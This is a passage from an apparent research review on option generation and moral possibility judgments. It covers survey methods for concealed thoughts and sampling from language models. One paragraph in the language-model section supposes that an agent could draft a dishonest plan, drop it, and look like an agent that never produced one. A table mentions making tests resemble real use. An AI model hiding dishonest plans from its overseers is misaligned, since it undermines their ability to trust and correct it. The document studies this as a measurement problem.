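The third column looks much like the experimental results. Judgments of ordinary actions barely change, immoral actions are judged impossible much more often, and physically impossible actions are judged possible slightly more often. These changes come from a single process that hurried people stop early, with no first answer that they later correct. Judgments of immoral actions change most because the evidence about them is weak, so the outcome depends more on noise.

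The evidence may be weak because the act is immoral. Thinking about how a driver could hijack a car might bring to mind both "people do that" and "nobody would do that". In that case, morality affects judgements of possibility, as Phillips and Cushman say, but it affects careful judgements too, so the gap between hurried and careful answers does not measure this effect.

The one-process account is testable because it predicts that time pressure can push denials towards 50 percent but never past it, as long as the evidence favours "possible" and people start midway between the boundaries. Harvard's "as many as half" is at that limit. The last column of the table shows that a general bias towards "impossible" can take the rate slightly past 50 percent, with only a few more errors on ordinary actions.

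Improbable events offer another test, because they are also hard to judge. *The Development of Modal Intuitions* asked 123 children and 40 adults whether 78 ordinary, improbable and impossible events could happen. At every age, people took longest over the improbable ones. If they were slowest there because the evidence is weak, a deadline should change judgements of improbable events most. But time pressure did not change the judgements of 52 other adults.

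This is some evidence that hurry affects judgements of immoral actions in particular, rather than every difficult judgement. It is not decisive, because the study included no immoral events and 52 people may be too few to reveal a moderate change. Also, in the model, an event that people answering carefully call impossible half the time would stay at 50 percent under any time pressure.

### Response times that people choose

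Researchers can manipulate response time by randomly assigning people to answer under a deadline, or measure it by letting them answer at their own pace. If people who call a hijacking possible take longer than those who call it impossible, a researcher might infer that the first group had to overcome an initial "no".

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) criticises reverse inference, which is reasoning from something observed, such as a fast answer, back to the mental process that supposedly produced it, such as intuition. People also answer fast when the choice is easy. In data from two sets of choice experiments, neither type of choice was consistently faster once the researchers took into account how strongly people preferred one option. By varying a standard experiment, they also reproduced, removed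 or reversed the link between speed and selfishness that earlier studies had reported.

The drift-diffusion model shows how this can happen. The average time to reach a boundary is (*b*/*v*) × tanh(*vb*), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With *b* set to 1 and the drifts that produce the careful answers in the table, careful people take 0.29 seconds to decide about an ordinary action and 0.91 seconds to decide about an immoral one, excluding reading time. In the model, the two decisions differ only in the strength of the evidence, but a researcher who saw only these times might conclude that people accept taxis by intuition and hijackings after deliberation.

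Comparing "yes" with "no" answers to the same action is more informative. If people start midway between the boundaries, the two answers are equally fast on average in the model. If people first rule out an action and then reverse that decision, "yes" answers should be slower. In *The Development of Modal Intuitions*, slow answers were not consistently more likely to be "yes", which is evidence against an initial "no" to improbable events. The same comparison for immoral actions would be a useful test of the default account.

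### Sorting answers by their actual speed

Random assignment protects deadline experiments from most of this criticism, because the hurried and careful groups contain the same kinds of people and judge the same actions. Acierno and colleagues gave up part of that protection. People in their careful condition often answered quickly, so the researchers counted every answer given in under 1.55 seconds as fast and every other answer as slow, regardless of condition.

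This is appealing because an answer that someone gives in a second is hardly reflective. But people in the careful condition chose when to answer quickly, and that choice may depend on their answer. Suppose each condition produces 100 answers about immoral actions, of which 40 are "impossible" in the hurried condition and 25 in the careful one, and 30 of the careful group's answers were quick.

| Quick answers from the careful group | "Impossible" among fast answers | "Impossible" among slow answers |
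|---|---|---|
| Kept in the careful group | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Moved, and 20 of the 30 were "impossible" | 60 of 130 (46%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Moved, and none of the 30 were "impossible" | 40 of 130 (31%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Sorting answers by speed can more than double the gap or reverse it, depending on who answers quickly. The 25 percent of careful answers in the first row is an average over quick and slow answers, and sorting splits that average in a way unrelated to the deadline.

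Acierno and colleagues checked their results by keeping the original conditions and dropping the quick answers from the careful one. The patterns were similar and the critical results stayed significant. This check removes only half of the problem, because dropping the 30 quick answers in the second row would still leave 7 percent in the careful group instead of 25. The researchers also report that it substantially reduced the amount of data, so quick answers were common in the careful condition. The safest analysis keeps every answer in its assigned condition, even though the gap will look smaller because some people in the careful condition were careless.

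### Better speeded experiments

Researchers can deal with the reading problem by matching the kinds of action for length and familiarity. For example, "steal a nut-free cake" and "order a nut-free cake" are equally long and differ in one word. Researchers can also let people read the story at their own pace and then show the action word by word, with the crucial word last, so that timing starts when people can first tell what the action is.

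If people tend to say "no" when hurried, a study needs a reversed version of its question. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* raises this problem for studies of moral dilemmas, in which people under time pressure often reject harmful actions. In the earlier studies it discusses, "no" meant both doing nothing and following a moral rule, so a hurried "no" could reflect either caution or principle. In a study of possibility, half the participants could answer "Is this possible?" and the other half "Is this impossible?", so that a bias towards "no" would shift the two groups' judgments in opposite directions. In the drift-diffusion example, this bias leads to immoral actions being judged impossible 52 percent of the time with the first question and 23 percent with the second. The average is 38 percent, close to the 37 percent found without the bias. However, the negative question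 takes longer to understand, which is a problem when participants have only 1.5 seconds.

Several deadlines are better than one because they can help distinguish two explanations. If hurried people merely stop collecting evidence early, denials that the hijacking is possible should rise towards 50 percent as the deadline shortens, then level off. In the model, denials rise from 25 percent to 37 percent when the boundaries are half as far away, and to 43 percent when the boundaries are a quarter as far away. If people start by excluding the hijacking, denials should be well above 50 percent at the shortest deadline that still lets them read, and fall as they get more time. Denials of ordinary actions show which deadlines are too short, because people who have read "hail a taxi" will not call it impossible.

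This comparison works best for single actions. If hurried people call immoral actions impossible 40 percent of the time on average, the rate could be near 40 percent for each action, which stopping early can explain. It could also be 80 percent for some actions and almost zero for others. If most careful people called an action possible and most hurried people called it impossible, with both versions of the question, that would be good evidence that people rule it out at first.

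## Separating unreported options from options that never came to mind

Speeded ratings show how people react to an action that a researcher has named. To find out whether drivers think of hijacking a car on their own, researchers still have to rely on what drivers report, and a driver can remember having the thought but leave it off the list. Such omissions lower the last factor in the product formula for reported options, the chance that a person discloses what they remember. Lists therefore depend on reporting norms, the shared expectations about which thoughts are worth mentioning or proper to mention.

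### Silly ideas and shameful ones

People answering a question normally try to say as much as the listener needs and keep to the point, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a basic expectation of conversation. A driver asked what they considered will therefore mention the taxi, the friend and the bus, but probably leave out banging on the engine, even if they thought of it.

People also leave out options to protect themselves. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, list three motives: fear of material consequences, worry about what others will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. A driver has little to fear from the law, since thinking of a hijacking is not a crime, but the other two motives apply to thoughts as well as actions.

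When researchers can check answers against records, they sometimes find a lot of concealment. Bursztyn and colleagues report a study of Ugandan businesses in which 85 percent of the firms that evaded tax denied it. Nobody can calculate the same figure for drivers who thought of a hijacking, because there are no records of people's thoughts. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared direct questions with a more private method across 30 years of studies and found that the bias was typically smaller than 10 percentage points. A bias near that size would still be large for an option that only 15 percent of drivers think of.

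A researcher can tell options that people thought of but didn't report from options that never came to mind by changing the instructions and including an option that is silly but innocent. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Instructions | List banging on the engine | List hijacking a car |
|---|---|---|
| "List what you considered" | 5% | 1% |
| The same, plus "include ideas you rejected at once" | 20% | 4% |
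| The same, on an anonymous form | 20% | 8% |

Here, asking people for their rejected ideas quadruples both figures, so people had been leaving out both options as irrelevant. Anonymity doubles only the figure for hijackings, which suggests that some people had thought of hijackings but hidden it.

### What an odd idea reveals about a person

People may have good reason to hide even the options they rejected, because others may infer their values from them. *Inverse option generation* tested in four studies whether people draw conclusions about someone's values from the options that come to that person's mind. In its example, a friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple wonders aloud about pizza, burritos or penne alfredo, then settles on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos could have come to mind just because they are common dishes. Penne alfredo is less obvious, so a listener might conclude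 that the friend must love it. Participants made inferences of this kind, apparently by reasoning backwards from a correct intuition that common and valued options come to mind most.

The same reasoning makes an admission about hijacking costly. Suppose an observer believes that 5 percent of drivers are violent, and that 20 percent of violent drivers would think of hijacking a car, compared with 1 percent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a driver who admits the thought has a chance of being violent, in the observer's eyes, of

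(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51 percent

Admitting to having thought of sneaking onto a bus is less revealing because the idea is common. If the observer thinks that 30 percent of people dodge fares, and that the idea would occur to 90 percent of them and 60 percent of everyone else, the admission raises the estimated chance that the person dodges fares only from 30 to 39 percent.

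People who anticipate these judgements should be most reluctant to report wrong ideas that are also unusual. Bear and colleagues' multiplying model also predicts that options both rare and bad will be missing from lists, so concealing an option and failing to think of it could produce much the same pattern.

The studies show what observers infer, but not that people edit their own lists in response. A researcher could test for such editing by telling half the participants that a stranger will read their list and guess what sort of person they are.

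The length of a list may also affect how others judge the person who wrote it. According to *Who Likes It More?*, a study of consumers, people assume that someone with a small consideration set likes each option in it more than someone with a large set does. If this applies to the driver, a list containing only a taxi and a hijacking looks worse than a list of ten ideas that includes the hijacking. Some people might then pad their lists to make an embarrassing item stand out less.

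### Instructions, anonymity and questions about others

The easiest remedy is to tell people to include ideas they rejected, as Morris and colleagues did in their food studies. This makes rejected ideas count as relevant answers, but it doesn't get people to report ideas they are ashamed of. It may also encourage people to make up bad ideas because the researcher evidently wants some.

Forgiving wording is meant to reduce shame, as in "Most people have ideas they would never act on. Please include those." Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping such a preface under 25 words and avoiding moral adjectives, since a long one draws attention to the question's sensitivity. They describe the evidence that forgiving wording works as mixed. The wording also suggests to participants that bad ideas are normal, which could lead some to report thoughts they never had.

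Anonymity can help people who worry about others' opinions answer truthfully. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment around a 2019 local election in which 4.2 percent of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 percent of those who answered online. But participants have to believe the promise of anonymity, and they have some reason to doubt it. Worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many psychologists recruit participants, once turned out to reveal personal information. Postcode, gender and date of birth together can identify 87 percent of Americans.

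Blair and colleagues explain why anonymity helps only in some cases. In their theory, people distort an answer only if they have somebody in mind, think that this person could learn the answer, believe they know which answer the person prefers, and expect bad consequences from giving a different one. Anonymity removes the second condition unless the person in mind is the participant, who wants to believe "I am not someone who thinks of that" and knows the answer anyway.

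Researchers can instead ask, "What would come to mind for a driver in this situation?" People can then mention a hijacking without admitting that they thought of it themselves. However, their answers describe what they believe other people would think of, and *Inverse option generation* suggests that ordinary people have quite detailed beliefs about this. A participant who never thought of hijacking may reason that a desperate driver would.

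A pair of such questions may be more useful than one. Bursztyn and colleagues describe surveys in which some participants estimated how many people would say they agreed with a policy, while others estimated how many would truly agree. A researcher could ask how many drivers would think of sneaking onto a bus and how many would admit it. The gap between the two estimates would measure how much concealment people expect, which could differ from how much occurs.

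### Pay for complete lists and the bogus pipeline

Paying participants for each item would give them a reason to search their memories and to include ideas that seem pointless. But the researcher cannot check whether the listed options really came to mind during the decision. Someone who thought of three options and earns 20 cents an item can invent five more in a minute and collect an extra dollar. Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, found that people value the options they come up with later less than the early ones. Paying for each item would therefore mainly add poor options, perhaps including immoral ones that played no part in the decision.

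The bogus pipeline makes lying seem pointless. Edward Jones and Harold Sigall, the psychologists who introduced it in 1971, attached participants to an impressive machine that supposedly measured their true attitudes. The researcher first makes the machine appear to work, typically by having it reproduce the participant's earlier answers, which the researcher has secretly obtained. The participant then predicts what the machine will show. People who believe in the machine expect it to expose a lie, and would rather admit to an unflattering attitude than get caught hiding it.

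A machine that detects attitudes is believable because attitudes last, but it is harder to believe that a machine can detect whether a particular idea crossed someone's mind ten minutes ago. A researcher would also have to attach the machine after the decision, since people who think it is reading their minds may try not to think of anything bad. The pressure to confess can produce false confessions. A participant who isn't sure whether they thought of the hijacking, and who fears that the machine will expose a lie, may say yes to be safe. The method also depends on deceiving people, which ethics committees allow only with good reason.

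### The list experiment

Survey researchers often need to know how common a behaviour is but not who does it. A list experiment, also called the item count technique, is designed to hide whether any one person does it. The researcher randomly divides participants into two groups, gives both a list of harmless items and adds the sensitive item to one group's list. Participants report only how many items apply to them.

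For the stranded driver, the instruction could be, "How many of these ideas crossed your mind before you decided?" One group sees calling a taxi, calling a friend, looking for a bus and phoning the airline. The other group sees the same four and sneaking onto a bus without paying. Suppose the first group's average answer is 2.10 and the second group's is 2.25. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the sensitive item must account for the difference:

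2.25 − 2.10 = 0.15

So 15 percent of drivers report having thought of sneaking onto a bus, although the researcher cannot tell which ones.

The method assumes that the extra item does not change how people answer the innocent ones, and that people count honestly. As *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out, anyone in the second group who says that all the items apply also reveals the sensitive one. A driver who thought of all five ideas must either reveal this or falsely answer "four". Researchers therefore include an innocent item that is true of hardly anyone, which here could be hiring a camel. Even so, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which used lists to estimate how many online participants use AI to do their tasks, about 5 percent of those who saw only innocent items said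 that all of them applied.

Inattentive answers are a greater problem. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against records of individuals, and in both the method did worse than a direct question. In one, on voting, the researchers found signs that people had given a plausible number without counting. If 10 percent of participants just pick the middle of the scale, which is 2 for four items and 2.5 on average for five, they add 0.05 to the difference between the groups. An idea that occurred to nobody would then appear to have occurred to 5 percent of drivers. In the other study, on the Ugandan firms, about 18 percent of the firms that the list method counted as tax evaders were honest, compared with 5 percent for direct questions.

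### Randomised response

In randomised response, chance decides whether a person answers the question. Each participant privately tosses two coins. Anyone who gets two heads (a 25 percent chance) says yes regardless of the truth. Everyone else says honestly whether sneaking onto a bus came to mind. A yes could therefore be due to the coins.

If *p* is the share of people who thought of sneaking, then

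P(yes) = 0.25 + 0.75 × p

If 34 percent say yes, *p* is (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 12 percent. A yes only partly hides whether a person had the thought. Everyone who had the thought says yes, so they make up about 35 percent of the people who say yes (0.12 / 0.34), nearly three times their share of all participants.

But a no clears a person completely, so innocent people who get two heads have a reason to say no when the rules require a yes. If a fifth of them do, the yes answers fall to just under 30 percent and the estimate to about 6 percent. If 41 percent do, the estimate is zero, and if more do, it is negative. Some of the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues collected did produce negative estimates, and the ratio of estimated to true rates varied widely across studies. Distrust is probably part of the reason. In one experiment they describe, more than 79 percent of participants said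 they had understood the procedure, but fewer than 23 percent trusted it to keep them fully anonymous.

### The cost in participants

Both methods hide individual answers by adding noise, and researchers need more participants to see through it. Blair and colleagues give the variance of a list-experiment estimate with two equal groups as

Variance = [p(1 − p) + 4V + 4c] / (N − 1)

Here *N* is the total number of participants, *V* is the variance of the count of innocent items, and *c* is the covariance between that count and the sensitive item. In the studies they analysed, *V* averaged 0.75 and *c* averaged 0.025. With *p* at 15 percent, the numerator is 0.13 + 3.00 + 0.10, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the innocent items. In a study of 2,000 drivers, an estimate of 15 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 23 percent.

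The table shows how many people are needed to get within 3 percentage points of a true figure of 15 percent. The double list experiment gives everyone two lists with different innocent items, and the sensitive item appears on one of them. This design roughly halves the variance.

| Method | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| Direct question, if everyone is honest | 540 |
| Randomised response, 25% forced yes | 1,750 |
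| Double list experiment | 6,900 |
| List experiment | 13,800 |

Whether the extra privacy outweighs this drawback depends on how much people lie. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 participants, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if concealment biases the direct estimate by more than 4 percentage points. If 3 percent of drivers think of hijacking a car and all of them deny it, the direct question is wrong by 3 points, but the list experiment would typically be wrong by more. So for very rare thoughts, probably including thoughts of most serious crimes, a list experiment of ordinary size is the worse choice even if everyone who has them denies it.

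Comparisons between situations need even larger samples. A list experiment could test whether drivers on the way to a deathbed merely find it easier to admit a wrong idea than drivers on the way to a holiday. But Blair and colleagues estimate that a study of 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 percentage points.

Neither method recovers an option that the person has forgotten. A driver who briefly thought of sneaking onto the bus but forgot the idea will honestly leave it out of the count or say no after tossing the coins. If 30 percent of drivers had the thought and half of them forgot it, a perfect list experiment would still give 15 percent. Both methods also name the option, so people can mistake an idea they have just read for one of their own, as in the yes-or-no check.

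### Attention to the option that people reject

Some measures do not depend on what people say. Kouchaki, Smith and Savani (2018), in *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice?*, ran eight studies with 2,217 people on whether morality reduces the feeling of having a choice. The paper opens with the example of Muhammed Chohan, who chased a thief he had seen rob a woman in her car and later said he had "no choice but to help".

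In most of the studies, people made a decision and then rated how strongly they agreed that they had had no choice. People who saw an issue as moral felt they had less choice. In one experiment, 212 students picked one of two chocolate bars after reading that most earlier participants had preferred one of them, either for its taste or because it was ethically sourced. About 72 percent of each group chose that bar, but the students who read about ethics reported having less choice (5.83 against 6.25 on a seven-point scale).

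Feeling that one had no choice is weak evidence about which options came to mind. Chohan could have stayed in his car, and he may well have considered it before deciding that he couldn't.

The last of the eight studies measured attention. Its 194 participants decided whether to advise a friend to have an abortion, accept marijuana, vote to ban guns in their neighbourhood, and recycle their junk mail. They had already rated, from 1 to 5, how much they saw each issue as a moral one. The two answers to each question were in closed boxes, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was over it. The researchers recorded which boxes people opened and for how long.

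The more people saw an issue as a moral one, the less they looked at the answer they went on to reject. Each extra point on the morality scale lowered the odds that a given look was at the rejected answer by about 10 percent, and this tendency grew as people approached a decision. Each point also cut the rejected answer's share of viewing time by 1.7 percentage points, or about 7 percentage points across the whole scale. Kouchaki and colleagues conclude that people disqualify the wrong option early.

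Participants had little reason to disguise the behaviour behind these results, which is an advantage over asking them for a list. But "rejected" here means only "not chosen". Someone who thinks that gun control is a moral issue might vote either way, and the researchers did not ask which answer each person considered wrong. People who see an issue as moral also tend to have already made up their minds about it, and people with settled views on any subject have little need to study the alternative. The task also biases attention toward the chosen answer, because people had to open its box to click on it. Anyone who opened one box and clicked immediately gave the rejected answer no attention.

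The main problem is that the researchers supplied both options, so the attention data cannot show whether the rejected one would have occurred to anyone unprompted. Even a participant who never opened the box marked "smoke the marijuana" knew that smoking it was an option, because in the story a friend had just offered some.

### Research on crime as an option

No published experiment on immoral options appears to have used a list experiment, randomised response, the bogus pipeline or payment for complete lists to find out what came to mind. The main experiments ask for possibility ratings instead, so participants don't have to disclose what they thought of.

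Criminologists have come closest to the question. Situational action theory, which explains why people commit crimes, holds that a person's morality filters out criminal actions before the person weighs them. Brauer and Tittle (2017), in *When Crime is not an Option*, tested this with 573 adults in the Dhaka District of Bangladesh. People with stronger personal morality, measured partly by their moral beliefs, were less likely to report contemplating violence when provoked. But the interviews took place face to face in people's homes, where others might have been listening. People who care most about being good may have fewer violent thoughts, be more reluctant to tell an interviewer about them, or both. A list experiment could separate these explanations, although with 573 people it would detect only very large differences.

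*Peeking into the Black Box of Offender Decision-Making* used video scenarios with 595 adults in Britain and sorted them into people who saw no criminal option, people who deliberated about one, and people who saw crime as the only option. Those who said they had deliberated also took longer, found the decision harder and felt less confident about it, which supports their self-reports. These measures are less useful for checking the reports of people who said that crime never occurred to them, because someone who thought of a theft and dismissed it in half a second would also answer quickly and confidently.

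A researcher could measure how often people leave out options that came to mind by making sure that people think of them. Suppose participants read six ideas aloud, including calling a friend and sneaking onto a bus, before deciding what the driver should do, and later list everything that came to mind. If 90 percent list calling a friend and 54 percent list sneaking onto a bus, the difference can't be because sneaking never occurred to them. Suppose that in a separate group that read no ideas, 18 percent list sneaking. Dividing 18 percent by 54 percent suggests that it came to mind for a third of them. This estimate is rough, and the true share may be higher, because people may forget their own passing thoughts more easily than ideas they have read aloud, and may find it easier to admit to an idea that the researcher gave them.

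## Sampling and questioning language models

A language model is a program that continues a text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A language-model agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a file browser or an email account. People who deploy agents have the same reason as psychologists to ask which options came to mind, because an agent that drafts a dishonest plan and drops it can behave identically to one that never produces such a plan, until something about the task changes.

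For a model, "coming to mind" could mean that the model is likely to output the option, that the option appears in the written reasoning (the text many models produce before answering), or that the model's internal activity represents the option even though the model never writes it down. Suppose a model advises the stranded driver in 100 runs. It recommends a taxi in all of them, rules out stealing a car in the reasoning of three, and shows internal activity associated with car theft in 40. Car theft came to mind in none of the runs, in three or in 40, depending on the definition.

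Researchers can measure the first of these from outputs alone, with counterparts of the methods they use on people.

| Method with people | Counterpart with models | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| First thing that comes to mind | Resampling: running the model many times from the same starting point | The answers come from one model, not from many people |
| Listing what one considered | Asking for a list of options | The list usually comes from a new run, not from memory of a decision |
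| Possibility rating | A direct question, or the probability of a text describing the action | The probability of a text depends on what people write about |
| Deadline | A cap on the length of the reasoning | Length is not time |
| Anonymity and indirect questions | Comparing models before and after training, and making tests look like real use | There may be no private answer to uncover |

Researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly without its earlier answers affecting later ones, whereas a person remembers the first answer. They can also measure the model's probability of producing an output without relying on it to remember or admit which options it considered. However, this probability is closer to a measure of what the model chooses than of which options it considers, and a choice gives little information about the other options.

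### Resampling in place of free generation

Repeated runs of a prompt can vary much less than the distribution the prompt asks for. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78 percent of the calls. They also asked it to output A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, and it returned A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70 percent A and 30 percent B.

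The scores behind the model's answers explain why. A model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the draw. If the best answer leads the second-best by *g* points and the temperature is *T*, the odds of drawing the best one are

P(best) / P(second) = e^(g/T)

For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues requested, the lead was more than 14 points. A lead of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting the service allows. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17.

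This matters for any study that counts options. Even if 200 runs all suggest a taxi, the model could suggest calling a friend once the prompt rules out taxis, though that answer may have had a one-in-a-million chance before. When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52 percent of the calls. Researchers can find the options that rank below the first by excluding each top answer in turn. This resembles taking taxis off the menu in the economists' models of consideration, and it has the same weakness, because naming the excluded option changes the prompt.

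Much of the concentration comes from later training. Companies first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions on five target distributions. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the target, so 0 is a perfect match.

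| Model family | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In another family, OLMo 2, the error grew at each of the three stages of later training, from 0.24 to 0.44. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both uneven five-way targets.

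Asking for the whole list in one answer avoids the problem of repeated draws. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's error was 0.52 when it gave one outcome per call and 0.03 when it listed outcomes or their probabilities in a single call. But a list shows which options the model can produce when prompted for variety, whereas repeated single answers show which option it produces when prompted for one.

This difference may explain why some researchers find models more inventive than people and others find them monotonous. A model can produce a broad set of options by listing many in one answer, even if it would give the same option every time it had to name only one. *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, a conference abstract by Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger, cites an early study by Poulsen and DeDeo (2023) for the claim that models generate broader and qualitatively different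 sets of alternatives than people do. In Kirfel and colleagues' own experiment, people blamed someone more after considering options that a model had generated than after generating options themselves.

Running a model 1,000 times does not replace asking 1,000 people, because runs from a single prompt differ only through the random draws, not through differences between individuals. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* raises this as a problem for psychologists who hope to replace participants with models, because a simulated population needs the variety of concepts that real individuals have.

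### Common and ideal amounts in model outputs

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, ran the flubbing experiment of Bear and colleagues on language models. They renamed the hobby "glubbing" and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, each with a grade from A+ to D−. The amounts averaged 45. In separate runs they asked for the average of the list and for a sample number, 100 times for each condition. These are the mean answers when the amounts formed a single cluster:

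| Amounts with the best grades | Average the model reported | Sample number |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the middle | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The model reported the average accurately in every condition, but its sample moved towards the better grades. The shift was about 2 hours upwards and more than 8 hours downwards. The 10-hour gap between the conditions is also smaller than the 27-minute gap that Bear and colleagues found between people's first numbers on a similar scale.

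GPT-4 leaned towards the ideal whether it was prompted for a first thought or a random draw, which made it closer to the children than to the adults in the tool study of Kominsky and colleagues. Its answers in the high and low conditions differed by 5.9 hours when it was prompted for the first number that came to mind, and by 5.0 hours when it was told to make sure that the sample followed the distribution. When high amounts had the best grades, the mean was still 47.0 even after a direct warning against sampling too high.

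Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a sample for each of 500 real quantities, such as hours of television and numbers of parking tickets. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 (68 percent) of the 444 quantities they could analyse, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

That baseline is probably too low. Many everyday quantities have a few very high values that pull up the average. If ten people tell 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 30 lies a week, the average is 6, and eight of the ten are below it. The ideal number of lies is also below the average, so a model that named a typical person's number would fall on the same side of the average as the ideal most of the time, even if the ideal had no influence on its answer. The glubbing experiment does not have this problem, because the researchers chose the amounts and reversed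 the grades.

The same test on base models shows how much of the tendency comes from later training.

| Model | Base: samples on the ideal side | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

On average, the base models were 12 points above 50 percent and the instruction-trained models were 19 points above it. So about two thirds of the tendency was present before instruction training, although skewed quantities may explain some of that.

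Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that models and people share a way of sampling but have different ideals, because the size of the shift in models did not correlate with its size in people (−0.02). But when they repeated the human study with a model to make this comparison, the mean sample was 3.7 for calories eaten in a day, 3.2 for hours of sleep in a night and 2.9 for dollars cheated on taxes. Of the 36 sample values they list, 32 lie between 2 and 6, whatever the quantity. The model was probably returning a default small number, much as GPT-4o returned 42, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence about its ideals.

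### Asking for a third option in a dilemma

Numbers are easy to score, but options for action are closer to what the stranded driver needs. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with moral dilemmas that offer two courses of action. For 164 of them, people with graduate training wrote two further options each. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in somebody the dilemma had left out. Thirteen models did the same task, producing 4,264 alternatives.

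The researchers compared the human alternatives with those of three models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. Judges generally preferred the models' alternatives, which also met more of the structural and ethical criteria but were somewhat less practical. This is good evidence that models can produce a third option on request, but it doesn't show whether one would come to mind unprompted, because the prompts asked for an alternative and described the kind wanted. The instructions also required each alternative to be ethically defensible, so the study could not have found immoral options even if the models were prone to produce them.

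Choi and colleagues also had people and 15 models choose among the two original actions and the two new ones. Humans wrote the new actions for one set of dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other.

| Who chose | Picked a new option, human-written set | Picked a new option, GPT-5-written set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41% | 82% |

The two sets contained different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap, but people's choices barely changed between the sets. This matters for option-generation studies that use a model to judge which listed options are good, because the judge may favour options written by a model. Comparisons between people's lists and models' lists would then be unfair.

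### Questions about possibility and the probability of a text

If a researcher asks a model whether the driver could hijack the next car, a single answer gives only a yes or a no. Researchers can get a graded rating by reading the probabilities of the two words before the model writes either. If "yes" has a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.28, the rating is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.28), or 0.69. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other words. When this remainder is large, the rating isn't reliable because it uses only a small part of the total probability.

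Instead of questioning the model, researchers can measure the probability it assigns to a description of the event. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings, each with several endings. "Baking a cake inside" could continue with "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (inconceivable, meaning that one cannot imagine it in any world). They first asked 149 people to sort the events into these four kinds, and people did so consistently. But when people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100, they put both impossible and inconceivable events near zero, and the ratings did not separate the two.

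Hu and colleagues tested five GPT-2 and Llama 3 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The probabilities that the models assigned to text distinguished all four kinds of event and also predicted people's likelihood ratings. In a model whose training the researchers could follow, the distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged later than the others, a little like the way children's judgements develop.

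*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reported a less favourable result, finding that models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Its test sentences differ in a single word, and they vary independently in whether the event is possible and whether that word is related to the rest of the sentence. The two results are compatible, because a model can separate two kinds of event on average and still rank many individual pairs wrongly. Individual pairs matter more for studies of options, because a researcher wants to know about a specific option, such as hijacking a car, rather than improbable events in general.

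Neither study included immoral events. The probability of a text is a poor guide for such events because it reflects how often people write about them. Car theft is common in crime novels and news reports, while asking an airport florist for a lift is not, so in a story about a stranded driver, a model could assign a higher probability to the theft. We could not infer from this which action the model would suggest to a real stranded driver.

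Wording also complicates the measurement, because a model can split its probability for one action among several phrasings. Suppose a model gives "steal a car", "hijack a car", "take someone's van" and "carjack a driver" a probability of 1 percent each, and gives "call a taxi" 3 percent. "Call a taxi" is the most probable single phrase, but the four phrases about stealing a vehicle add up to 4 percent. Hu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing different endings to the same opening. For an open-ended problem, researchers have to group the phrasings of each action, and the result depends on how they do it.

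Language models make it easier to test the linking assumption behind possibility ratings. A researcher can have a model rate 240 actions and, in separate runs, generate several thousand suggestions for the same problems. People would tire long before giving that much data. If actions with high ratings rarely appear among the suggestions, ratings are a poor guide to what the model outputs.
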